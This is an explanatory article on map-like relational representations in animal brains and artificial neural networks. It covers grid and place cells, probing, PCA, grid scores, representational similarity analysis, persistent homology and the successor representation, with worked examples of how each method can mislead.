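# Map-like relational representations in neural networks, and whether interpretability can find them

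## What counts as a map-like representation

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another. It lets an animal or artificial system draw inferences and plan routes beyond its direct experience. The American psychologist Edward Tolman popularised the idea in 1948, writing about rats in mazes. Neuroscientists later found cells in the mammalian brain that seem to provide part of such a map for physical space, and researchers now look for similar codes in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. If a trained network contains a map of its surroundings or task, researchers might be able to read it to learn how the network represents the world. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what "map" means, and people use the word for several different things.

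### Rats, place cells and grid cells

In experiments that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, hungry rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding any food. Then the experimenters put food at the end. Within a day or so, these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout without being rewarded, which psychologists call latent learning. The result was hard to reconcile with the behaviourist view that animals learn only which responses are rewarded.

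Latent learning shows that the rats learned something about the maze, but not that they learned a map. Tolman's main evidence for a map came from the 1946 "sunburst" maze. Rats first learned a roundabout path to food, then the experimenters blocked it and opened a fan of 18 new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 took the path that led almost straight to the food. But a lamp was shining behind the food, so the rats may have simply run toward the light. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments from the 13 published studies of this kind and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17 percent of the experiments. More often, the animals chose a path next to the blocked one. The sunburst maze was the most famous demonstration of a cognitive map, but the case for the concept now relies heavily on brain recordings.

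Those recordings began with John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky, who reported in 1971 that 8 of 76 cells in the rat hippocampus responded to where the animal was. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Burgess, 2014) recounts that the finding met with much scepticism but held up well. A place cell fires only when the animal is in one or a few particular locations. In a different room, the same cells may fire at unrelated locations.

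In 2005, May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Trondheim found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which feeds the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module share the same lattice spacing and orientation but have shifted lattices. A rat has a handful of modules, with spacings that increase in steps. One module alone can't specify a unique position because its pattern repeats. In a straight corridor, for example, a module that repeats every 30 centimetres has the same activity at 10 centimetres as at 40. A second module that repeats every 40 centimetres distinguishes those two spots, and the combined pattern repeats only every 120 centimetres.

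The usual account of what grid cells are for is path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Somebody who walks three metres north and four metres east with closed eyes can still work out that the start is five metres away, and in roughly which direction, though the errors pile up with distance. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why a set of shifted copies suits the job. If one cell of a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the same one, whichever of the first cell's many spots the animal was standing on. A single update rule therefore works everywhere. (Why artificial networks trained to track position sometimes form grid-like units is a separate and much more contested question.)

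Recordings suggest that grid cells can distort their lattices and re-anchor them locally, rather than keeping one uniform grid over the whole world. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded groups of grid cells at once and found that on a wheel-shaped track the lattices of individual cells became distorted, while the cells kept their positions relative to one another. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, had mice search an arena for a lever and then run home, often in the dark. During this task the regular lattice vanished from the usual firing maps. The cells re-anchored to the lever box partway through a trial, so they tracked position in several local frames rather than one global frame. Pairs of cells that had fired together during free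 foraging still did so.

### Activations, and four ways to study them

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each position in the input. Each list is called an activation. An activation is roughly comparable to the firing rates of a population of neurons, but a researcher can record every number exactly and overwrite any of them. One can also treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The network's representational geometry is the arrangement of these points for different items, described by the distances between them.

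A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a running activation h, which it updates by the same rule at every step: h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the new input. Anything the network retains of the past must be stored in h, so a recurrent network that must report its position from its movements alone has to do some form of path integration. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps more of the past available. As *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) explains, the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and updates the vectors through successive layers. Attention lets later tokens retrieve information from earlier ones. A transformer can therefore often do without a running position, because it can retrieve what came next the last time the same word appeared.

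Researchers can study activations without changing them. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen variable from activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without requiring a chosen variable, so researchers can use it to plot a thousand dimensions in two or three. It also works on brain recordings; Gardner and colleagues used it as a first step, to reduce the firing of 149 grid cells to six dimensions.

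Other methods change a network's activations and measure the effect on its output. Ablation removes part of an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. However, the network may then fail only because the ablation put it in a state that never occurs in normal operation. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input, so the replacement is at least something the network produced. Qin and colleagues use a version of patching in which they assemble "mosaics" from activations recorded on different prompts and observe how the answers change.

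### Four claims about one small grid

A statement that a network "has a map" can mean any of these:

1. **Decodability.** A probe can read the information from the activations.
2. **Geometry.** The distances between activations mirror the relational structure, that is, the pattern of links among the items (a grid, ring, tree or order), apart from which items fill it.
3. **Use.** The network's outputs depend on that geometry.
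4. **Transfer.** The structure carries over to new items and new routes.

A toy case keeps them apart. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, devised a task in which a language model reads a random walk over a grid of words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes a version with sixteen common nouns on a grid of four by four. Here is a made-up grid of that kind:

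```
apple   chair    river   lamp
spoon   horse    cloud   shirt
stone   bread    clock   piano
glove   candle   tiger   ladder
```

The model receives only a walk through this layout, such as "apple chair horse bread clock cloud river", and never the layout itself. Each word in the walk is a neighbour of the one before, and the model's task is to assign its probability to words that can come next.

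Suppose first that the network gives each noun its own vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others. A linear probe can then read off the row perfectly if its weights are the sum of the sixteen vectors, each multiplied by its word's row number. But the same method works for any other numbering, including the rows of a scrambled grid. Every pair of words is also the same distance apart, √2, so "apple" is no closer to "chair" than to "ladder". The probe can therefore decode the grid even though the geometry contains no grid, and its success shows only that the activations identify the word. Training the probe on twelve words and testing it on the other four would expose the problem, because when the vectors are perpendicular, the training words provide no information about the rows of the others.

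Even if PCA reveals a neat four-by-four sheet, with neighbouring words side by side, the network may predict the next word by another method. After "horse", attention can find an earlier "horse" in the text and copy the word that followed it, without using the sheet. The sheet might be a by-product. If each activation mixes in a little of the preceding word, neighbouring words will have similar activations whether or not later layers use that similarity. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models form geometry that matches a grid in the prompt but often cannot use it flexibly.

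Showing that a network uses a map-like layout requires a specific kind of intervention. If a researcher patches in the whole activation for "piano" and the network then predicts the neighbours of "piano", the activation matters, but the same could happen if the sixteen words were represented by perpendicular vectors, which have no map-like layout. A better test is to shift the activation for "horse" one column to the right along the sheet. If the network now predicts the neighbours of "cloud", the layout itself contributes to the prediction.

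Even that doesn't show that the network can transfer what it learned to new nouns. It may have arranged these sixteen during a long walk and need an equally long walk to arrange sixteen others. A network that had learned the general structure of grids could need less training. Given that "chair" is to the right of "apple", "spoon" is below "apple" and "horse" is below "chair", it could infer that "horse" is to the right of "spoon" without ever seeing the two together, and it could do the same with nonsense words. A network might also predict single steps from its sheet but be unable to produce a new route, such as the six-step trip from "apple" to "ladder".

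The four claims get progressively harder to establish, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, a network could handle new words and new routes without a sheet in its activations if it stored a list of which words are adjacent and searched it on demand.

### Coordinates or links

That last network has a graph. In a coordinate map, each item has a location in one shared space, and any relation between two items follows from their locations. In a graph, the system stores only the links between items and computes routes as needed. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, reserve "cognitive map" for the coordinate kind, but the term is also commonly used for both. They also distinguish topological graphs, which record only which places connect, from labelled graphs, which add local distances or angles.

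On the four-by-four grid, a coordinate map stores two numbers per word, 32 in all. "Bread" is at row 3, column 2, and "lamp" is at row 1, column 4, so subtracting their coordinates shows that "lamp" is two rows up and two columns to the right. A graph stores 24 links between adjacent words, and the route from "bread" to "lamp" follows four of them. But a graph can easily represent a wall between "horse" and "cloud". Removing the link between them makes the shortest route three steps, while the coordinates would still place the two words side by side.

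Human navigation suggests that people can find new routes using links between places, without accurate coordinates. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then sent them from object to object. On successful trials, 63 percent of the direct routes and 90 percent of the routes around a new barrier were ones they had never walked. Yet in an earlier test in the same maze, where people had to head straight for an unseen target, the average error was around 70 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. People in the 2014 study also tended to pick the physically shorter of two routes with the same number of junctions, which points to a labelled graph. New routes are therefore weaker evidence for a coordinate map than Tolman's argument might suggest. Peer and colleagues think that people can hold both kinds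 of representation at once, and cite a brain-imaging study in which some regions tracked straight-line distance and others tracked distance along paths.

The same choice exists in artificial networks, and Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give it a compact form. Write Φ(u) for the vector that stands for item u. A network can score whether v follows u in either of two ways:

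- Lookup: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v). The vectors are arbitrary, and the weight matrix W stores the links.
- Geometry: Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v). The vectors themselves store the links, through how they line up.

With lookup, the grid is in W, so plotting the vectors reveals nothing about it. With geometry, the vectors show the overall layout, including the distance between items that never occurred together in training. This storage is coordinate-like, although the space may have many more than two dimensions.

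This distinction determines where to look for a system's world model (its internal representation of the state of an environment and how that state changes, which it uses to produce its outputs) and how to interpret a failure to find something. It also affects editing, because changing one stored link has a local effect, while moving one item in a shared space alters its relation to everything else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that such interdependence may limit attempts to edit or remove what a network has learned.

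It also matters when a system combines the relations it reads. Suppose a system reads that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol. According to Qin and colleagues, it could place Carol two generations below Alice as it reads, or it could store the two links and combine them only when a question requires it. In the second case, the stored activations don't contain "Alice is Carol's grandmother" until someone asks, so a researcher who probes for it beforehand and finds nothing has not shown that the system lacks the family tree.

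## How map-like codes are detected in neural activity

Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of an animal's neurons and have limited means of changing their activity, so most of their methods for finding maps rely on recordings alone. These methods can show that position is decodable from neural activity, or that the activity has a map-like geometry, but they reveal much less about whether the animal uses this information. The same methods are easy to apply to artificial networks, with a unit's activation in place of a firing rate, but they produce the same kinds of false positives there.

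### Rate maps and the grid score

In the oldest method, the experimenter analyzes one cell at a time. While a rat wanders around a box, the experimenter records its position and the time of every spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse), then splits the floor into small bins and divides the number of spikes in each bin by the time the rat spent there. The result, usually after some smoothing, is a rate map. For an artificial unit, the map is the average activation in each bin over many simulated paths. A place cell's map has one or a few bright spots, and a grid cell's map has a lattice of them.

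To measure how regular the lattice is, researchers slide a copy of the rate map over the original and correlate the two at every offset. If λ(x) is the firing rate at location x and τ is the offset, the spatial autocorrelogram is

r(τ) = corr[λ(x), λ(x − τ)],

with the correlation taken over the bins where the two copies overlap. (*Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* leaves out offsets with fewer than 20 such bins.) At zero offset the correlation is 1. For a hexagonal lattice it is high again at the six offsets that carry each firing spot onto a neighbouring one, so the autocorrelogram has a central peak with six others around it.

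The grid score uses only the ring that contains those six peaks. The researcher rotates the ring, correlates it with the unrotated version and computes

grid score = min(r60, r120) − max(r30, r90, r150),

where r60 is the correlation after a 60-degree rotation, and so on. An idealised case shows how this separates patterns. If the brightness around the ring follows a cosine with n peaks, rotating it by an angle α gives a correlation of cos(nα).

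| Pattern | r30 | r60 | r90 | r120 | r150 | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal lattice (n = 6) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Square lattice (n = 4) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stripes (n = 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Because a square lattice scores so badly, *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* adds a second score for square patterns. This score compares rotations of 90 and 180 degrees with rotations of 45, 135 and 225 degrees.

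Laboratories compute the grid score in different ways. *Angular and linear speed cells in the parahippocampal circuits* uses averages in place of the minimum and maximum. For a cell with r60 = 0.8, r120 = 0.5, r30 = −0.4, r90 = −0.3 and r150 = 0.1, the usual formula gives 0.4, while subtracting averages gives 0.85. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* tries a series of circular samples of the autocorrelogram and keeps the highest score, which also raises the scores of irregular maps. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the variant of the score used to set it.

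### Irregular maps with high grid scores

A unit can get a high grid score without firing in a lattice. The score is based on the autocorrelogram, which depends on the offsets between firing spots. Three spots at the corners of an equilateral triangle have six offsets, all the same length and 60 degrees apart, so they produce a ring of six peaks, as a real grid cell does. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) reports this problem in artificial networks, where units with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern got high scores. The paper treats the number of units above a threshold as an upper bound on the number of grid cells.

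Random maps can also get high grid scores. Filling a map's bins with random numbers and then blurring them (low-pass filtering) produces bumps of similar size and spacing, which in some maps happen to fall in a roughly hexagonal arrangement. If a researcher scores several hundred units and shows only the best 25, the patterns in those units may be due to the same kind of chance. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units in a network Banino and colleagues had trained to track position in 2018 had no higher grid scores than low-pass filtered noise. This comparison is part of a longer dispute over grid units in trained networks.

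The noise has to resemble the units in other ways too. Many artificial units cannot have negative activations, so Schaeffer and colleagues applied a threshold to their filtered noise. For one family of training targets, most of their networks had grid scores comparable to or lower than those of this noise.

Studies of real neurons generally use a different baseline. In *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice*, the researchers shifted each cell's whole activity record in time relative to the animal's path, by a random interval of at least 30 seconds, and moved the part that ran past the end to the beginning. They repeated this 1,000 times per cell and counted it as a grid cell only if its real score exceeded the chance level calculated from the shifted records. The shift preserves the path and the rhythm of the cell's activity but breaks the link between activity and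 place.

This is a good test of whether firing depends on location, but a weaker test of whether the pattern is hexagonal, because a cell with several stable but irregular firing spots may score higher than its shifted versions. Scrambling the bins of the rate map is a weaker test still. It removes all smoothness, so the scrambled map's autocorrelogram is flat apart from the central peak, and almost any real map looks structured by comparison. A claim to have found grid cells needs comparisons with both time-shifted data and smooth noise whose bumps are the same size as the cell's firing spots.

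The grid score can also miss a grid because a rate map averages over a whole session. If the lattice shifts partway through, the average blurs it, as in the lever task of Peng and colleagues.

### Place-like units in untrained networks

A unit can meet the criteria for a place cell more easily than those for a grid cell, because a place cell needs only a firing spot of reasonable size. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love placed a simulated agent at 289 positions in a virtual room and fed its views in 24 directions from each position to networks designed to recognise objects. Many units met the criteria for place cells, border cells (which fire near walls) or head-direction cells (which fire when the animal faces a particular way). Linear probes could decode the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall.

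The same was true of untrained networks with random weights, probably because neighbouring positions offer similar views and even a random network turns similar images into similar activations. When the researchers removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and retrained the probes, performance dropped about as little as when they removed units at random.

Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial cell types may be inevitable in complex systems and unnecessary for spatial cognition. The reviewers whose comments appear with the paper thought this went too far. Most of the tuned units also depended on heading, as if they responded to a particular view of a wall, whereas many cells in the hippocampal region don't depend strongly on heading. The rodent cells also keep their tuning in the dark, which a purely visual account can't explain. One reviewer added that describing a null hypothesis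 isn't enough, because someone still has to show that real recordings are no better than the null. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain.

Place-like units in a trained network seem to be evidence that training created a map only if a network with the same architecture and inputs but random weights has fewer or weaker place-like units.

Luo and colleagues did not look for grid cells in the untrained networks, so their results don't settle anything about grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported grid-like maps in a trained vision network. The network received single images of a room and learned to output its location through 256 simulated place cells. It had no memory from one image to the next, so it could not add up its own movements. Even a convincing grid-like map is therefore not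 by itself evidence of path integration.

### The 60-degree test in brain scans

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and each point in the image averages over a very large number of neurons, so it cannot produce rate maps of single cells. In 2010 Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess introduced an indirect test and applied it to people moving around a virtual arena. The shared lattice axes of a grid module point in six directions, 60 degrees apart. If movement along an axis produces a slightly different total signal from movement between axes, activity in the entorhinal cortex should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement θ turns through a full circle.

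The orientation of the lattice, φ, is unknown and differs between people. Researchers estimate it from one half of the data by fitting

signal = a cos(6θ) + b sin(6θ) + other terms,

which gives φ = atan2(b, a)/6. (The function atan2 returns the angle of the point with coordinates a and b.) On the other half they fit

signal = β cos(6(θ − φ)) + other terms.

A positive β means that the same six directions produced a stronger signal in both halves. The split is needed because fitting the orientation finds the best match to whatever noise is in the data. In the half used for fitting, the size of the wave, √(a² + b²), is therefore above zero even for pure noise. In the other half, noise gives a β that averages zero.

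The split doesn't remove effects that recur in both halves. For example, the signal might rise whenever someone heads toward a prominent landmark. A narrow peak at one direction is a sum of waves of many frequencies, including waves with five, six and seven cycles, so it can produce a positive β in the six-cycle analysis. Researchers therefore repeat the analysis with other numbers of cycles, and a convincing result appears at six but not at five or seven. They also need to check that people moved in all directions about equally often and at similar speeds.

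A more serious doubt is about what a genuine six-cycle signal measures. If the shifts between a module's lattices cover the space evenly, about the same number of cells is active wherever the person stands. The total would then be flat, whatever the direction of movement. Grid cells can produce the signal only with some extra ingredient:

- Some grid cells may also respond to head direction, with preferred directions along the lattice axes.
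- Cells may fire less after recent activity, which would matter more on paths that cross the same cells' firing spots again and again.
- The shifts may be unevenly distributed, so that the totals don't cancel.

Ikhwan Bin Khalid, Richard Kempter and colleagues modelled all three in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*. They found that aligned head-direction tuning explained the signal best and that uneven shifts had no clear support. The available recordings were not enough to confirm or rule out the effect of recent activity. The size of the signal also depended considerably on the paths people took. The scan result is therefore decent evidence of a six-cycle signal tied to direction, but less direct evidence of grid cells. This also matters for studies that apply the same test to movement through "spaces" of concepts.

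### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the arrangement of a whole set of activations with a hypothesis, or with the arrangement in another system. It is common in neuroscience, and David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used it to study how language models arrange items such as the days of the week. They average the activations for each item over many prompts, which gives one vector per item, and subtract the mean of all these vectors. Writing c̃ᵢ for the result, they define the distance between items i and j as

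Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(c̃ᵢ, c̃ⱼ).

The hypothesis takes the form of a second table, T. For N items on a ring, Tᵢⱼ is the smaller of |i − j| and N − |i − j|, the number of steps the short way round. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables over all pairs:

RSA = Spearman's ρ between {Dᵢⱼ} and {Tᵢⱼ}, for i < j.

Only the order of the distances counts, so a stretched ring can still score 1.

Subtracting the mean matters because activations in language models tend to share a large common component. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) look almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their mean, (10, 0), is subtracted. David and Fomin also compared their results with random data that kept the common component, to make sure that component wasn't producing the scores.

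A moderate RSA score is harder to interpret than it looks. Here are the distances for four items on a line and on a ring, with their ranks (tied values share the average rank):

| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Line, ranked | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Ring, ranked | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

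The average rank is 3.5. For each pair of items, we multiply the line rank's deviation from this average by the ring rank's deviation. These products sum to 6, and the squared deviations sum to 15 for the line and 12 for the ring, so the rank correlation is 6/√(15 × 12), or about 0.45. A network that arranged the items in a perfect ring would score 0.45 against the line template. The two shapes differ only in the distance between the first and last items, so that pair is worth checking separately. A report of one template's score should also include the scores of plausible alternatives.

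The usual baseline for RSA is a permutation test, which shuffles the item labels and counts how often the shuffled data fit as well as the real data. The test is weak when there are few items. Four labels can be arranged in 24 ways, but eight of those give the same ring, so even a perfect ring ties with a third of the shuffles. With seven items, the share falls to 14 in 5,040, or one in 360. After a prompt declared a new order for the days of the week, David and Fomin tested all 5,040 orderings and found that the declared order fit best.

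Shuffling does not rule out the possibility that the distances reflect the order in which items were presented. Brain activity drifts over time, so items shown one after another may evoke similar activity for that reason alone. Items close together in a prompt's list may likewise end up with similar activations. David and Fomin could rule this out for their rings, because the first and last items were neighbours in the geometry despite being furthest apart in the list. Brain experiments can rule it out by varying the order of presentation.

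Researchers also compare networks with brains by using linear regression to predict the activity of recorded cells from that of artificial units. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this favours networks with higher-dimensional activity, which gives the regression more patterns to combine. Across several architectures, networks with higher-dimensional rate maps did predict mouse recordings better, though Schaeffer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Such comparisons should at least include control networks with a similar number of dimensions.

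### Waves from principal component analysis

A neat plot of the first few PCA components often shows only that activity changes smoothly. It can look like evidence of a map that the analysis did not assume, because PCA requires no template.

Suppose a researcher records activations at evenly spaced positions around a circular track, and the similarity between any two activations depends only on how far apart the positions are. Call it S(i − j). PCA looks for patterns across positions that this table of similarities merely rescales, and waves have that property:

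Σⱼ S(i − j) cos(kj) = Ŝ(k) cos(ki).

Here k is the number of cycles around the track and Ŝ(k) is a constant. The same holds for sines. If similarity falls off gradually with distance, the longest waves have the largest constants, so the first two components are one cycle of a cosine and one cycle of a sine. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. A large collection of units would give nearly the same plot if each unit's activity were independent random noise, smoothed along the track. On a straight track, the first component is roughly half a cycle and the second a full cycle, so the plot is an arch, which is easy to mistake for a ring with a gap.

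*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) analyses simulated place cells that evenly cover a two-dimensional box. The principal components of their activity are approximately striped waves. Waves with the same spacing but different directions are equally good solutions, and so is any mixture of them. Two waves at right angles make a square grid, and three at 60 degrees to one another can make a hexagonal one. Sorscher and colleagues also trained a single-layer network on the place cells' activity, using a learning rule equivalent to PCA. With broad place fields, the network learned square grids even though it had no movement to track.

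PCA results should therefore be compared with those from random signals that have the same smoothness. On the word grid from the previous section, a tidy four-by-four sheet would confirm that neighbouring words have similar activations, but the waves and corners in the plot would give no further information.

### Persistent homology

A further method ignores most details of distance and looks for holes. Persistent homology starts with a cloud of activations and links any two that lie within some distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. Whenever three points are all linked to one another, the triangle between them counts as filled. The method records when each separate piece, loop or enclosed cavity appears and when it disappears. Features that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the shape of the data, while brief ones are usually noise. (Persistent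 cohomology, which some of the studies below use, is a closely related calculation.)

With the ring's distances, the four items above join into a loop at distance 1, which lasts until the diagonals fill it in at distance 2. With the line's distances, no loop appears. The method therefore separates two shapes that had a rank correlation of 0.45. However, four random points can also form a rough square, so a serious analysis needs many more points.

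For a module of grid cells, the expected shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moving one lattice spacing along either of two axes returns the population to the same activity, so each axis forms a loop. A torus has one piece, two independent loops and one cavity, and Gardner and colleagues found this signature in rat grid cells while the animals ran and while they slept. A square lattice also produces a torus, so this test does not replace the grid score.

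A torus is not very surprising in neural activity recorded while a rat runs around a box. If the cells have shifted copies of one lattice, their joint activity must lie near a torus, whether connections between the cells maintain the pattern or each cell follows the animal's position separately. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* makes a related distinction between shapes that periodic inputs impose, such as the circle of head directions, and shapes that a network generates internally.

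Recordings without two-dimensional movement are more informative. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. The torus persisted across sessions, but its alignment with the virtual track shifted. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports a torus in rat pups ten days after birth, before their eyes and ears open and before they walk or explore. Together with the sleep recordings, these results are strong evidence that the brain generates the torus internally instead of copying it from the places the animal visits.

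Spike timing also affects whether the torus appears. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) shifted recorded spikes in time by random amounts. Shifts of around 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus or the hexagonal rate maps. Larger shifts, of up to about 500 milliseconds, destroyed the torus but left the grid scores almost intact. Their analysis of the recordings and a simple model suggests that rhythmic firing is key to making the torus visible. A missing torus is therefore weak evidence against a grid code, and a torus that does appear needs to be compared with results from simulated cells that have the same rate maps and rhythms but no connections to one another.

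## Why learning what occurs together produces map-like geometry

A network can arrange its activations like a map without being trained to navigate. Often it only has to learn what tends to come next or nearby. For example, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" appear near many of the same words, so a network that gives them similar activations can use the same weights to predict the words around both. If every item's activations resemble those of its neighbours, the activations together form the ring, line or grid that underlies the data. This is the simplest known source of map-like structure, and small cases are easy to work out by hand.

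### The successor representation

For a walk among places, the exact version of the idea is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It describes each place by the number of future visits a walker can expect to make to every place, with later visits counting for less. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that a walker at s steps to s′ next, and let the discount γ be a number between 0 and 1. Then the table of expected visits is

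M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

The identity matrix I counts the present visit, γT counts visits one step ahead, and so on. The code for place s is row s of M.

A learner can build this table without knowing T. Each time it steps from s to s′, it adjusts its estimate for every place x by

ΔM(s, x) = η [1(x = s) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)],

where η is a small learning rate and 1(x = s) is 1 if x is the current place and 0 otherwise. Apart from that marker for the current place, the rule pulls the code for s toward a discounted copy of the code for the place that came next. Places that follow one another therefore end up with similar codes.

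Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that place cells carry this code, with each cell standing for one place and firing in proportion to the expected future visits there. In an open room, this produces the familiar round firing spot. Near a barrier, the spot stays on one side because an animal on the other side won't arrive soon. On a track that the animal always runs in one direction, the spot stretches backwards because the visit becomes predictable before the animal arrives. Recordings from rodents show both the distortion around barriers and the backward stretching.

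The successor representation also applies to things that aren't places. In one experiment that Stachenfeld and colleagues modelled, people watched sequences of abstract images that followed a random walk on a graph with several tight clusters. Images from the same cluster evoked similar activity in the hippocampus, as the theory predicts. But the theory doesn't fit all the brain data. It predicts larger place fields near a reward, while a study of rats swimming around a ring-shaped pool found fields of about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues call their account of reward effects incomplete.

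The successor representation combines features of the coordinate maps and graphs in the first section. It is built entirely from links, so it reflects walls, but it also gives every place a position relative to every other. It also helps with planning. If R lists the reward at each place, the value of being at each place is MR, so when food moves, the animal only has to update R. A new wall is harder to handle because it changes the expected visits between many pairs of places.

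### A ring of seven places

Take seven places in a ring, numbered 0 to 6, and a walker who steps clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the code for place 0 is

```
place      0     1     2     3     4     5     6
visits   2.48  1.64  1.17  0.96  0.96  1.17  1.64
```

and the other six codes are the same list shifted around the ring. The codes for places one, two and three steps apart are 1.39, 2.11 and 2.45 apart. Distances between codes thus follow distances along the ring.

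The eigenvectors of T show what PCA will find. An eigenvector is a pattern v across the places that T only rescales, so that Tv = λv. Each term in the series for M then rescales v too, and the total is

Mv = v / (1 − γλ).

On the ring, these patterns are waves. For a wave with k cycles, the average of its values at a place's two neighbours is λ = cos(2πk/7) times its value at that place.

| Cycles around the ring | λ | Eigenvalue of M | Share of variance, mean removed |
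|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 10 | none |
| 1 (sine and cosine) | 0.623 | 2.28 | 84% |
| 2 (sine and cosine) | −0.223 | 0.83 | 11% |
| 3 (sine and cosine) | −0.901 | 0.55 | 5% |

The shares of variance come from the squared eigenvalues because the codes are the rows of M. As on the circular track in the previous section, the first two principal components arrange the places in order around a circle, even though the learning rule doesn't specify one.

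The map that PCA recovers depends on how far ahead the learner predicts. Suppose the code for each place were just its row of T, the probabilities for the next step. Places one step apart on this ring have no possible next place in common, while places two steps apart share one. The strongest pair of waves now has three cycles and accounts for 65 percent of the variance. PCA still gives a circle, but the places go around it in the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5. So giving similar codes to items with similar neighbours yields the right map here only if the neighbours include places several steps away.

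These are also the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which mathematicians use to find the natural divisions of a graph. For this walk, the Laplacian is I − T. In a house with two rooms and a connecting door, the slowest wave is positive in one room and negative in the other, changing sign around the doorway. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that a brain with access to these waves could pick out doorways as subgoals. Changing γ changes only the weights of the waves, and a longer horizon puts more weight on the slow ones.

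### Why the waves are poor models of grid cells

In a two-dimensional room the waves repeat across the floor, and Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells encode them. The waves resemble grid-cell firing only loosely. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of the theory, notes that the eigenvectors lack the hexagonal repetition of grid cells unless the environment is hexagonal. In a rectangular room, their spacing can also differ along the room's length and width, which is seldom seen in real grid cells. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledged this difference and thought that extra constraints, such as a ban on negative firing rates, would correct it.

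Dorrell and Whittington point out that each "module" of eigenvectors has only two members, a problem that seems harder to fix. Eigenvectors of this kind must be perpendicular to one another, so on the ring there are only two for each number of cycles, a sine and a cosine. Any other shifted copy is a mixture of those two. A real grid module has a large population of shifted copies, which suits it to path integration. Many of the eigenvectors also look like bands or shapeless blobs, and they become grid-like only if the animal wanders at random. Real grid cells keep their hexagonal patterns across a wider range of behaviour.

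The waves can still be useful to an artificial agent. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) tests an agent that uses them directly in a small walled grid with 84 free cells, where the goal switched between two locations every 250,000 steps. Since the long-run total of each wave is the wave itself times 1/(1 − γλ), the agent had to relearn only how much reward went with each wave. Its returns stayed near the maximum through every switch, while two comparison agents lost most of theirs. The comparison was uneven, because those two agents worked from pictures of the grid and the spectral agent received its cell location directly. The designers also built the map into the agent and wired its choices to it, whereas a network trained on text isn't guaranteed to have such a map or use it.

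### From steps between places to words in a sentence

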